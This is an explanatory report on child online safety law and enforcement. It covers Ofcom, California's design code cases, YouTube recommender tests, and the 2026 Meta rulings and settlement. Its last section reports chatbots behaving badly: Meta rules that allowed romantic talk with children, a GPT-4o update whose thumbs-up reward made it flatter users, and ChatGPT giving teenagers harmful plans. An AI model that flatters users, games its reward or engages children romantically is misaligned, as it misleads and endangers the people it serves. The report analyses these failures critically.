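Ofcom has issued more fines but has had trouble collecting them. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told members of Parliament in October 2026 that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines it had imposed under the Online Safety Act. Four of the sites had blocked British users, and three were still operating without changes. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes this account from the political website Guido Fawkes.

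Ofcom's early work on child protection also focused on problems other than recommendations. In January 2025 it opened its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025), which dealt with age checks on adult sites. A regulator can more easily see that a site has no age check than prove that a recommender has shown too many harmful posts, but even exact rules don't help much against a foreign site that ignores them.

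### California's act in the courts

California's legislature passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act unanimously in 2022. It applies to businesses whose online services people under 18 are likely to use. Before the act took effect, NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Netflix, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. So far the courts have ruled only on preliminary injunctions, which are temporary orders that stop a state from enforcing a law while a case continues.

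| Date | Court | What the order blocked | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 18, 2023 | District court | The whole act | Free speech |
| August 16, 2024 | Ninth Circuit (appeals court) | The duty to report on and reduce risks to children, with provisions tied to it | Free speech |
| March 13, 2025 | District court | The whole act again | Free speech, with vagueness as a further ground for some provisions |
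| March 12, 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Four limits on the use of children's data, and the ban on "dark patterns" | Vagueness |

A dark pattern is an interface that undermines a user's ability to choose freely, such as a screen that makes the privacy option hard to find. The 2026 ruling also left the 2024 block in place.

The case went back and forth partly because NetChoice made a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole rather than one use of it. In July 2024 the Supreme Court clarified, in another NetChoice case, that a court must first work out everything a law covers, then ask whether the unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. The Ninth Circuit found that the district court hadn't done this in 2023. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) blocked the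 act a second time on a new argument, and the Ninth Circuit again found that the evidence didn't cover enough of the law.

Both sides could claim a partial victory in the 2026 ruling. NetChoice correctly says that five of the six provisions it challenged remain blocked, but its count leaves out the provisions it didn't challenge. The decision revived age estimation and most of the requirements for protective default settings, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Those provisions could take effect from April 2, according to *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

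It was less clear whether the state would enforce them. Holland & Knight noted that California had previously agreed to delay enforcement while NetChoice renewed its challenge, and might agree to do so again. The case returned to the district court, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). The March decision is the latest ruling listed in NetChoice's timeline.

### The objection that the act makes companies police speech

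The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws about speech. If a law treats speech differently because of its content, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest, and laws often fail this test.

NetChoice's objection worked best against the duty to report on risks. This duty required companies to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material, and then reduce the risk. NetChoice said this would turn companies into "roving censors" for the state. The state replied that it was regulating how companies managed data, not what they published. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 2024 because the act defined the practices companies had to assess partly by harmful content, so companies couldn't assess them without judging content.

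NetChoice's members have a commercial interest in the outcome, but civil liberties lawyers also supported the objection. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* welcomed the 2024 ruling but noted that privacy protections unrelated to content often don't violate the Constitution. The British code raised a similar worry. The ICO's *FAQs on the 15 standards of the Children's code* includes the question of whether the ICO would now police what social media sites recommend to young users.

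NetChoice then extended the objection to the entire act. Under the act, cartoons, games, music or celebrities that appeal to children are one sign that a service is likely to attract them. NetChoice argued that the act therefore singled out certain content, and in 2025 the district court agreed. The state replied that this definition only identifies which businesses have duties, and that ride-hailing, ticketing and payment apps would have the same duties if enough children used them.

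The Ninth Circuit found the state's argument persuasive. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, wrote that the definition lists six separate signs and that any one is enough to meet it. Two of them depend on how many children use the service, so a company can often tell from audience data whether the definition covers its service, without looking at the content. NetChoice also hadn't shown how many services the act covers. If the act burdened speech on 20 social networks, for example, a court would still need to know whether it covered 30 or 3,000 services in total.

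The age estimation rule also raised a speech question. It requires businesses to estimate users' ages with reasonable certainty or give everyone the privacy protections meant for children. The district court thought this would make companies collect private information and restrict what people could see. The state replied that estimating an age isn't speech, and offered evidence of methods that need no extra data. The Ninth Circuit noted that a company could skip the estimate by giving everyone the children's protections. It sent the question back for more evidence without declaring the rule constitutional.

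The objection is much stronger against some rules for children's video than others. A law can require autoplay to be off by default without anyone having to judge a cartoon, but a rule against disguised or worthless cartoons has to describe their content. That may be one reason American regulation of children's video so often relies on privacy law, as it did in the Disney case, even when much of the concern is about what children watch.

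### The objection that the act is too vague

The second objection would apply even if the act had nothing to do with speech. A law must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids and obey it. California's act barred businesses from using a child's data in any way that they know, or have reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. It also restricted profiling, collecting unnecessary data and reusing data for new purposes, with exceptions for practices in "the best interests of children".

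The state argued that the plain meaning of "materially detrimental" is causing meaningful harm, and gave examples such as connecting a child with a sexual abuser or recommending tobacco, alcohol or gambling. Smith answered that these are extreme cases. The act gave no guidance on lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings, which are much more common.

The state also pointed out that family courts have applied the "best interests" test for years. But a family court decides about one child after hearing evidence about that child, while a recommender's designers have to decide in advance for every child who might use it. One child may fall asleep to a bedtime cartoon, while another keeps watching for two hours. A judge could probably say what was best for each, but the designer has to choose one default for both.

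The state's last reply was that a business breaks the rule only if it knows about the harm or has reason to know. This requirement would normally make a law clearer, because a company that couldn't have known isn't liable. But it doesn't help a company that knows the facts and still can't tell whether the law counts them as harm. For example, a company may know how many children watch after ten o'clock but not whether that is "materially detrimental".

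This uncertainty could cost companies up to $2,500 in penalties per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 1.4 million children, as many as in the TikTok case, could bring a penalty of up to $3.5 billion, whereas the ICO's fine was about £9 per child. The Ninth Circuit also read the act as covering harm to any single child, so a company with millions of young users could be liable if one of them reacted badly.

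The act originally gave some businesses 90 days to fix a problem after the attorney general notified them, so they could find out what the rules meant before paying a penalty. But the legislature had tied this provision to the risk reports, so when a court blocked the reports in 2024, it blocked the provision too. The courts still have to decide whether the legislature would have passed the rest of the act without it.

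The British wording isn't quite as open as California's. The ICO's standard refers to uses of data "shown" to be harmful, and to industry codes and government advice that a company can look up. Its "best interests" test has the same problem as California's, but British companies had the ICO's explanations before the code took full effect, and the fines so far have concerned more definite duties.

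Supporters of California's act think the legislature can fix it. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, points out that the phrase "best interests of children" appears only in exceptions. Deleting those exceptions would make the rules clearer and stricter, but a company could no longer justify an unusual practice by showing that it helped children.

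EPIC also notes that newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid the vague terms, but Holland & Knight expects the ruling to help challenges elsewhere because other states' codes use such language. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, is more optimistic about what states can do. She filed a brief on behalf of Common Sense Media supporting the act, and notes that in September 2025 the same court upheld a different California law, which covers addictive social media. That law applies to sites that personalize feeds, and personalization is easier to recognize than harm to a child's well-being.

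### What companies changed and what test accounts received

In July and August 2021, shortly before the British code took full effect, several companies changed their defaults for teenagers. YouTube turned off autoplay for users aged 13 to 17, Instagram began making new accounts private for users under 16, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. The timing suggests that the code played a part, and the changes fit its standards on default settings and nudges. But American lawmakers were also pressing these companies, and the changes weren't limited to Britain, so it's hard to say how much the code contributed.

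These defaults depend on the age the company has on record. A 13-year-old who gave a false birth date didn't necessarily benefit, nor did a toddler on a parent's account. The defaults also didn't restrict which videos the recommender showed teenagers. Researchers have tested the recommender by creating accounts with a child's age and recording what YouTube recommends.

In 2023 the Tech Transparency Project, an American nonprofit, simulated two nine-year-old boys in the United States who liked video games. The Star's *YouTube's recommendations send violent and graphic gun videos to 9-year-olds, study finds* explains that the accounts were identical except that one clicked on YouTube's recommendations and the other ignored them. YouTube recommended violent and graphic gun videos. The design is good for testing whether clicking makes a difference, but with only one account of each kind, chance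 could explain part of any difference between them.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, set up eight American accounts with various ages, genders and interests and analyzed a month of recommendations. Gallagher (2024) reports in *New research points to failures by YouTube in protecting children* that in February 2023 YouTube recommended to a 14-year-old girl's account a video in which two Minecraft characters had hanged themselves. Another video, which discussed suicide or self-harm and carried a YouTube content warning, came up four times for both the girl's account and a teenage boy's.

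A second pair of accounts belonged to a fictional 13-year-old boy and a 30-year-old man. Both had watched and subscribed to male lifestyle channels, including one that often posts misogynist content. YouTube had banned the misogynist influencer Andrew Tate, but it recommended 12 videos featuring him to the boy's account and 10 to the man's. Neither user had shown any interest in him.

Gallagher concluded that YouTube doesn't seem to treat teenagers differently from adults with the same interests. The result is consistent with that, but the sample is too small to establish it. If each of the 22 recommendations was equally likely to go to either account, the totals would differ by at least two about 83% of the time. The boy's slightly higher total could therefore easily be due to chance, and the test could also have missed a moderate amount of protection. The stronger finding is that an account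 with a stated age of 13 received the videos at all, because even one case shows that the safeguards can fail.

Both tests used American accounts and came before Ofcom's codes took effect, so they don't show whether either British code works. For a useful test, researchers would create many matched accounts of 13-year-olds and 30-year-olds in Britain and the United States, and record the share of harmful recommendations before and after a rule took effect. If that share fell more in Britain than in America for the teenagers but not for the adults, the rule would be a likely explanation. It is too late to collect the "before" data for Ofcom's rules, but researchers could still collect it for future rules.

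### Open standards and exact rules

The earlier cases show where each British code would help. No British regulator has decided these cases, so the table gives a likely reading of the rules.

| Case | ICO's design code | Ofcom's recommender measures |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm posts in a teenager's feed | Applies if the site used the child's data to choose them | Name this content directly |
| A disguised cartoon in which a pig is tortured | Applies if the site used the child's data to choose it | Apply if the cartoon counts as violent content |
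| A family's pool video recommended to the wrong adults | May apply, because the video contains the child's data | Don't apply to adults' feeds |
| A worthless AI-generated counting song | Hard to apply without evidence of harm | Apply only if the company identifies such songs as harmful |

The ICO's open standard has the advantage in the pool video case because it can cover a danger that its drafters never imagined, and few people before 2019 would have thought to write a rule about this one. But YouTube's engineers wouldn't have found the danger by reading the words "the best interests of the child." Someone would have had to notice where the recommender was sending the videos and then decide that the standard applied.

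Ofcom's measures are better suited to self-harm posts because Ofcom has already decided that a feed of them is against a child's interests. The ICO's code leaves a company to work that out, and Lagone's evidence at the inquest suggests that a company might get it wrong. An engineer can build and test a filter for self-harm content, though people still have to decide which posts count.

Neither code does much about the counting song. The detrimental-use standard requires evidence of harm, and researchers have not yet shown that these songs are harmful in themselves. A regulator could apply the best-interests standard without such evidence, but it would then have to define a good children's song. YouTube has the same difficulty with its quality principles, but it can revise them much more easily than a regulator can defend a fine in court.

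The European Union combines the two approaches. Its Digital Services Act sets a very broad duty for platforms open to minors, which must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that explain the duty in more detail. They recommend that minors' accounts be private by default and that features such as autoplay be off. They also advise platforms to rely more on what children say they want to see than on what they watch. This directly addresses the problem with watch time, at least for children old enough to say what they want. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform has met its duty.

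If companies can comply just by following detailed rules, those rules need regular revision. Otherwise a company has little legal reason to look for dangers the rules don't list. But revision is slow. In June 2025, a month before its children's codes took effect, Ofcom was already consulting on additional measures. A later draft of the code still had two numbered places for some of these measures marked "not used", and Ofcom has to submit changes to a government minister before they can take effect.

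Open standards can also become more exact if the regulator publishes its decisions about particular features. For example, the ICO could examine autoplay for young children and announce what it considers acceptable before it fines anyone. Companies would then have a clear rule for autoplay and would still be responsible for dangers that nobody had listed. The regulator would need the staff to examine such features and the power to make companies comply. Ofcom's unpaid fines show that even a regulator with exact rules may lack that power over companies abroad.

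## The 2026 rulings and settlement over Meta and YouTube

While courts were blocking parts of California's design code, states and private plaintiffs sued companies under older laws over services that keep young people watching and scrolling. Three of these cases produced results in 2026.

In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in a $6 million verdict. The verdict survived a challenge in June, and Meta appealed in July. Of the three cases, only this one had YouTube as a defendant. A damages verdict doesn't require a company to redesign anything.

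New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, won twice against Meta. On March 24 a jury in Santa Fe found that the company had misled the public about the safety of its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jurors had to count minors whose use of the platforms resulted from not being properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if informed. The 75,000 total equals about two-fifths of the state's average monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17.

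Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase without a jury. On August 6 he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, which in law means an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for mental health treatment, and to follow a list of rules for five years. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year plan, but Biedscheid thought the plan would pay for harms that don't exist yet. He also reduced the amount because other companies share the blame.

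Meta promised to appeal, as Chabba (2026) reported in *US*, an article for the German broadcaster DW. The five years stop running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for introducing the main safety features, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. (A $25 billion order against Meta, described in Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*, comes from a separate case.)

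The largest case ended without a verdict. Twenty-nine states began a federal trial against Meta in Oakland on August 18. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, and the judge approved the deal the same day after questioning the lawyers, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that the deal took effect on August 27. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). New Mexico isn't among the 47 states, so its order is separate from the deal.

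Meta will pay between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years, according to CyberInsider, so the usual figure of $17 billion is a maximum. WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* reports that Meta's net profit in the previous quarter was around $16 billion, so even the maximum is little more than three months' profit. Many of the thousands of other lawsuits over young people's mental health will continue.

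### What Meta's staff knew

Companies rarely publish internal accounts of what went wrong and why. For Meta, the nearest substitute is the exhibits in the New Mexico lawsuit, though each side chose its documents to win.

The judgment contains evidence of what teenagers' feeds were built to do, though it quotes no target for the hours teenagers would spend. In a June 2023 presentation that the state introduced, Meta's researchers wrote that engagement terms had an especially strong influence on ranking for teenagers. A ranking formula like YouTube's combines several predictions, so this suggests predicted engagement counted for even more in a teenager's feed than in an adult's.

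Notifications had a similar purpose. "Teen Fundamentals", a May 2020 presentation that was also a state exhibit, included a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions and then to less time spent. The presentation drew on nearly 80 of Meta's own product studies. It also said that the part of the brain responsible for judgment and planning is still developing in teenagers, and that their attraction to novelty and reward makes them "very vulnerable". That vulnerability is a reason to be careful about using notifications to bring them back to the app.

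One of the most damaging documents was Meta's own exhibit, "Late Night Use", dated August 2022. It reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behavior associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours that were probably replacing sleep. Witnesses for the state described an internal report from 2018 in which staff called autoplay and endless scrolling "addictive-like". Both features were still in use when the case came to trial.

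The documents about contact with adults are harder to interpret. In a June 2019 document introduced by the state, Meta's staff reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. The judgment doesn't give the share for ordinary adults, so we can't tell how much the recommender was responding to the groomers' interests. In an October 2020 chat, also a state exhibit, an employee blamed the feature People You May Know for 80% of the adult-minor connections that broke the rules. The feature may have been unusually dangerous, or it may only have produced most connections of every kind. In either case, staff knew that Meta's own recommendations were introducing adults to children, four years before the Wall Street Journal investigation of Instagram led to similar complaints.

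Managers also had to decide how many heavy users were enough to justify a change. *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* (Lubin, 2026) describes a 2017 email exchange about research showing that 1.3% of people in the United States spent 30 or more hours a week on the app. Adam Mosseri, now head of Instagram, thought that sounded like a lot. The researcher replied that it was a judgment call whether the group was big enough to act on. Lubin, who isn't neutral because he was an expert witness for the state, points out that if 1% of teenagers are harmed and the other 99% are fine, a measure of the average user will hardly change.

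Lubin also quotes a 2020 email, read into evidence, about blocking the devices of people who broke the rules. The "permanent" block for child exploitation lasted one year, and Meta did not block the devices of people identified as sex offenders. Meta could truthfully have told the public that it had a "permanent" block, and a parent would have misunderstood it.

Using such documents in court may make companies less candid in future ones. In the Oakland trial, Mosseri had to answer questions about documents showing that Meta's lawyers had changed a report on teen safety. He denied a cover-up, according to KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*. A company that expects its research to be used in court also has a reason to do less of it. The settlement partly addresses this by creating an independent research foundation, to which Meta will provide data from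 users who agree to share it. But the heaviest users may be less willing than others to share their data.

### Did the platforms cause the harm?

Meta's experts, among them the psychologist Laurence Steinberg, testified that studies don't definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Meta also pointed to other causes, such as poverty and violence, and to other platforms. In a 2024 Pew survey that Meta introduced as evidence, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily, compared with 50% for Instagram.

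The state relied heavily on Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, who estimated how many mental health problems would disappear if children had no exposure to social media. He used a 2023 survey of New Mexico students, adjusted for other differences the survey recorded, and reviewed the medical literature. He concluded that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they wouldn't have had without social media. They made up 21% of the children with at least one concern.

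Together these figures imply that nearly half of the children (10% divided by 21%) had at least one concern. That is a broad category, and the problems Ward measured include sleeping less than eight hours. A single survey also can't show whether the problems or the Instagram use came first, since a depressed teenager may turn to Instagram for company. Jean Twenge, another state witness, answered this by citing studies that follow the same teenagers over time and experiments in which people who cut back became less lonely and depressed.

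Biedscheid accepted Ward's and Twenge's evidence and found the approach of Meta's experts too restrictive. But he was applying a legal standard, which is easier to meet than a skeptical scientist's. Meta's conduct had to be a substantial cause of the harm, not necessarily the only or main one.

Ward's figures also cover social media as a whole. They don't isolate Meta's share or separate the effects of notifications, autoplay and the ranking goal, so even a reader who accepts the figures can't tell from them which feature Meta should change first.

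### What Meta has to change

The table compares the New Mexico order with the main terms in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Both sets of rules concern users under 18.

| | New Mexico order | Settlement with 47 states |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram | At most 90 hours a month | Two hours a day and none from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits |
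| Notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or in school hours, with exceptions such as messages from connections | Off by default at the same times |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden |
| Contact by adults | No recommending minors' accounts to unconnected adults, and no messages from those adults | Not among the terms in California's summary |
| What the feed maximizes | No change | No change, but teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalized |
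| Who checks | Meta reports to the court twice a year | An independent auditor |

The limit on recommending accounts is the most relevant to what happened with home videos on YouTube. It controls who sees a child's account, which a check on each photo can't do. Biedscheid wrote that he was granting no relief on Meta's algorithms, but this rule restricts what one of them can recommend. Meta's system can still predict that a man would like a particular girl's account, as long as it doesn't recommend the account to him. But the rule covers accounts that belong to minors, so it may not protect a child whose parent runs the account.

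Another part of the order deals with false alarms. Jonathan Talley, who commands the state's internet crimes unit, testified that most of Meta's reports of suspected child abuse material were "junk tips". Police needed a warrant to open about 75% of the reports because nobody at Meta had looked at the contents. Meta's detection had low precision, which created extra work for the police. Meta must now have a person review every New Mexico report of new material before sending it.

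Some of the ordered measures are themselves proxies. Under the settlement, Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, which measures the speed of its responses but not their quality. In New Mexico, Meta must improve its detection rate for new abuse material by at least 5% over five years, from a baseline that Meta reports.

### Why the feed kept its goal

Arvind Narayanan, an expert on algorithms, testified that Meta could train its recommender for other purposes, such as education or safety. It could also ask users more often what they value, and measure value over longer periods than its usual short experiments cover. Biedscheid repeated this testimony in his findings but did not order Meta to make any of these changes.

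His first reason was that the state's requests were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". A parent can see whether a notification arrived at 11 p.m., and the state can take Meta to court if it did, but nobody outside the company can check whether a feed gives enough weight to well-being, and people would disagree about how much is enough. The state had wanted a monitor to oversee such things. Using a comparison Meta had proposed, Biedscheid answered that a monitor normally measures a factory's pollution, while this one would also have decided which pollutants to test for and how much of each was acceptable.

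This is a good objection to what the state asked for, but it doesn't rule out every order about a feed. For example, a court could order Meta to remove predicted time spent from the ranking formula for users under 18. That rule is definite, but checking compliance would require access to Meta's code. The auditor in the settlement will have broad access to information and could perhaps check this.

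Biedscheid's second reason was that Meta was the only company in the case, so a ban on its autoplay, endless scrolling or personalized ranking could have sent teenagers to rivals. The settlement tries to solve this with a conditional term. If other platforms agree to similar limits, Meta's daily limit drops to one hour and its night block grows to nine hours. Meta has urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the measures, according to Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms*, but its rivals may gain teenagers' time by refusing.

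The last reason was that Biedscheid thought orders about autoplay, scrolling or recommendations could violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. He had held that Section 230 didn't block the state's claim, because the claim concerned Meta's design and not anyone's posts. Lubin noticed the tension between that holding and his view of the remedy.

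A platform can show the same posts with or without a midnight notification, so that design choice can be separated from content, even though the posts are part of the attraction. Critics of this approach who argue that design and content are inseparable have a stronger case on ranking, because choosing which posts to put first resembles what an editor does. One decision that Biedscheid relied on treats TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression. That helps a plaintiff get past Section 230, which covers only other people's content, but it also helps the company claim First Amendment protection.

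Biedscheid's caution is harder to justify for autoplay, which Meta could turn off without changing the order of any posts. His time limit arguably restricts speech more than turning off autoplay would, and Meta could raise this on appeal. After 90 hours, a teenager in New Mexico can't read anything on Instagram until the next month, and the order doesn't let a parent make an exception.

### What a time limit leaves alone

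According to Lubin, the most active 1% of New Mexico teenagers spent more than 30 hours a week on Facebook and Instagram between 2020 and 2024. The next table applies the limits to three hypothetical teenagers in a 30-day month.

| Hours a day without a limit | Under the New Mexico order | Under the settlement, if no parent lifts the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4.3 (30 hours a week) | 3 on average | 2 |

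The New Mexico limit affects only very heavy users. Because it is monthly, a teenager can still spend six hours a day on the apps for 15 days. The settlement's limit prevents such binges and affects many more teenagers, but only until a parent lifts it. Neither limit works if the platform has the wrong age on record, and Meta's limits don't apply to YouTube.

Time limits should help most with harms that grow with hours of use, such as lost sleep. They do much less to protect teenagers from a post that encourages self-harm, which can appear in the first minute. For a teenager who uses the apps for an hour a day, the feed is unchanged, and Meta still profits from getting that teenager to stay for two. Techopedia's *Meta's $17 Billion Child Safety Settlement Puts a Meter on the Machine* makes the same criticism in its headline, saying that the deal "Leaves the Machine Running".

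Still, a limit can be useful when nobody can state the right goal, because it restricts how far the system can pursue the wrong one. The option of a feed without personalization goes further, because it removes the prediction of what will hold a particular teenager's attention. But unlike the settlement's other main protections, it is off by default, and the teenagers who most need it may be the least likely to turn it on.

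## Written rules for chatbots and toys that children use

Judge Biedscheid declined to order Meta to give more weight to well-being in its feed because nobody could state precisely what that meant. A chatbot seems easier to instruct because it runs on a language model, a program trained to write text, and its maker can tell it in plain English not to flirt with children. But the maker still has to write the right rule, and training has to make the model follow it.

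### Meta's rule on romantic talk

On August 14, 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2025).

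*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes one rule that made it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." The Decoder (2025) reported that the document's examples included calling an eight-year-old a "work of art". The rule's only exception was describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the Reuters story as republished by Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them, and that they had conflicted with its broader policies. Senator Edward Markey's office complained in a letter that Meta hadn't revised the rules until Reuters made them public. Meta's account puts the change slightly earlier, but in both accounts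 Reuters's reporting prompted it. Meta later blocked its chatbots from discussing romance or self-harm with teenagers.

The document shows a kind of failure that better screening can't fix, though it doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots talked to children in this way. The fake Peppa Pig cartoons got into YouTube Kids despite breaking YouTube's rules, whereas a Meta chatbot that flirted with a child could have been following its rules exactly. If testers had checked 1,000 replies to children against the document, and 50 of them were romantic without describing sexual actions, all 50 would have passed. The rule was also fairly easy to apply, so labelers might have agreed with one another and seen no sign of a problem.

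Willison understood why Meta kept the document confidential but found the secrecy frustrating, because such documents are among the best evidence of how a chatbot will behave. There is a good case for publishing them. Unlike the details of a spam filter, which help spammers, a published rule about flirting with children gives almost nobody an advantage, and parents who read this one could have told Meta what was wrong with it.

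### An update that flattered users

OpenAI had run into the opposite problem with ChatGPT that April. The company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. But an update to the model GPT-4o made ChatGPT more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

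The cause was probably in the training. At one stage, software scores the model's responses using several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

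The next table uses invented numbers to show how that can happen. The total is the main score plus the chance of a thumbs-up multiplied by the value assigned to a thumbs-up. OpenAI's real formula is surely more complicated.

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main score | 8 | 5 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 60% | 90% |
| Total if a thumbs-up is worth 5 | 11 | 9.5 |
| Total if a thumbs-up is worth 15 | 17 | 18.5 |

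Once a thumbs-up is worth more than 10, training favors flattery, even though nobody has changed a word of the written rules.

A thumbs-up is better evidence than a minute watched, because someone has to give it, while autoplay can add minutes after a toddler has left the room. But both measure only what users like at the time. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. YouTube had made a similar change after relying on watch time.

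OpenAI could have caught the problem before launch. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. But no test measured sycophancy specifically, and a trial with a small number of users went well. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, so this one had some of the same bias as the training. (Google's engineers had similarly used watch time to judge a model that predicted watch time.) OpenAI trusted the trial over the testers and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

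OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It has since committed to blocking a launch over behavior problems even when user trials look good.

OpenAI's account mentions emotional over-reliance as a risk, but it doesn't mention children. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called such over-reliance a "really common thing" among young people, according to Ortutay's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026).

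### Principles for users under 18

In 2025 a watchdog group's researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, extreme diets and self-harm. Ortutay reports that it typically warned them about the risks and then gave them detailed, personalized plans. The same year, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their 16-year-old son, who killed himself after discussing suicide with it. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that the chatbot had also given him links to expert help. In both cases ChatGPT did some of what a cautious rule would require, but not enough.

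On December 18, 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments:

- Put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals.
- Encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help.
- Treat teenagers neither as adults nor as small children.
- Set clear expectations.

The model should also take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, body image, dangerous activities and requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

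These commitments resemble the open standards in Britain's first design code, but OpenAI combined them with some exact rules. ChatGPT may not take part in first-person romantic or sexual roleplay with a teenager, even if the request is fictional, historical or educational, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*. This rule is much stricter than Meta's old one, and it also covers an obvious way around a ban, asking for the same thing as a story.

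The first commitment is useful because it sets which goal takes priority. If a 14-year-old asks ChatGPT to help hide an eating disorder from her parents, being helpful and keeping her safe lead to different answers. An unranked list of good qualities would leave the model to choose between helpfulness and safety.

### Which users get the teenage version

The principles only help if ChatGPT detects that a user is a teenager. OpenAI began estimating this in January 2026 with a model that uses account age, the times of day when a user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about. The prediction can override a stated birth date and change over time.

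Since August 18, 2026, anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or whose age the model estimates to be under 18, automatically gets a version called ChatGPT for Teens (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI says it uses the under-18 protections when it is unsure of someone's age. An adult can remove them by verifying their age with a selfie or government ID. Like Ofcom's default, this puts the inconvenience on adults, who are better able to deal with it than children.

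OpenAI's age prediction has a gap similar to the problem of a toddler using a parent's YouTube account. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once someone has verified their age. If a father verifies his age and his daughter then uses his account every afternoon, age prediction won't detect her. OpenAI presumably stops because adults would object to repeated checks, but it could let a parent set up a separate profile for a child on the same device.

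Even when the model correctly judges that a nine-year-old is under 18, the child can get a version whose rules OpenAI wrote for teenagers. The company acknowledges that age prediction is "not perfect", but neither its announcement nor its help page gives an error rate.

### The October 2026 rewrite

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also dropped most of the rules on style.

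The summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions no change to the under-18 principles. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI kept them, but it probably did, because it had launched ChatGPT for Teens based on those principles only ten weeks earlier.

Parts of the rewrite address the flattery problem, including its criticism of a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Users can ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because they would probably like to hear it.

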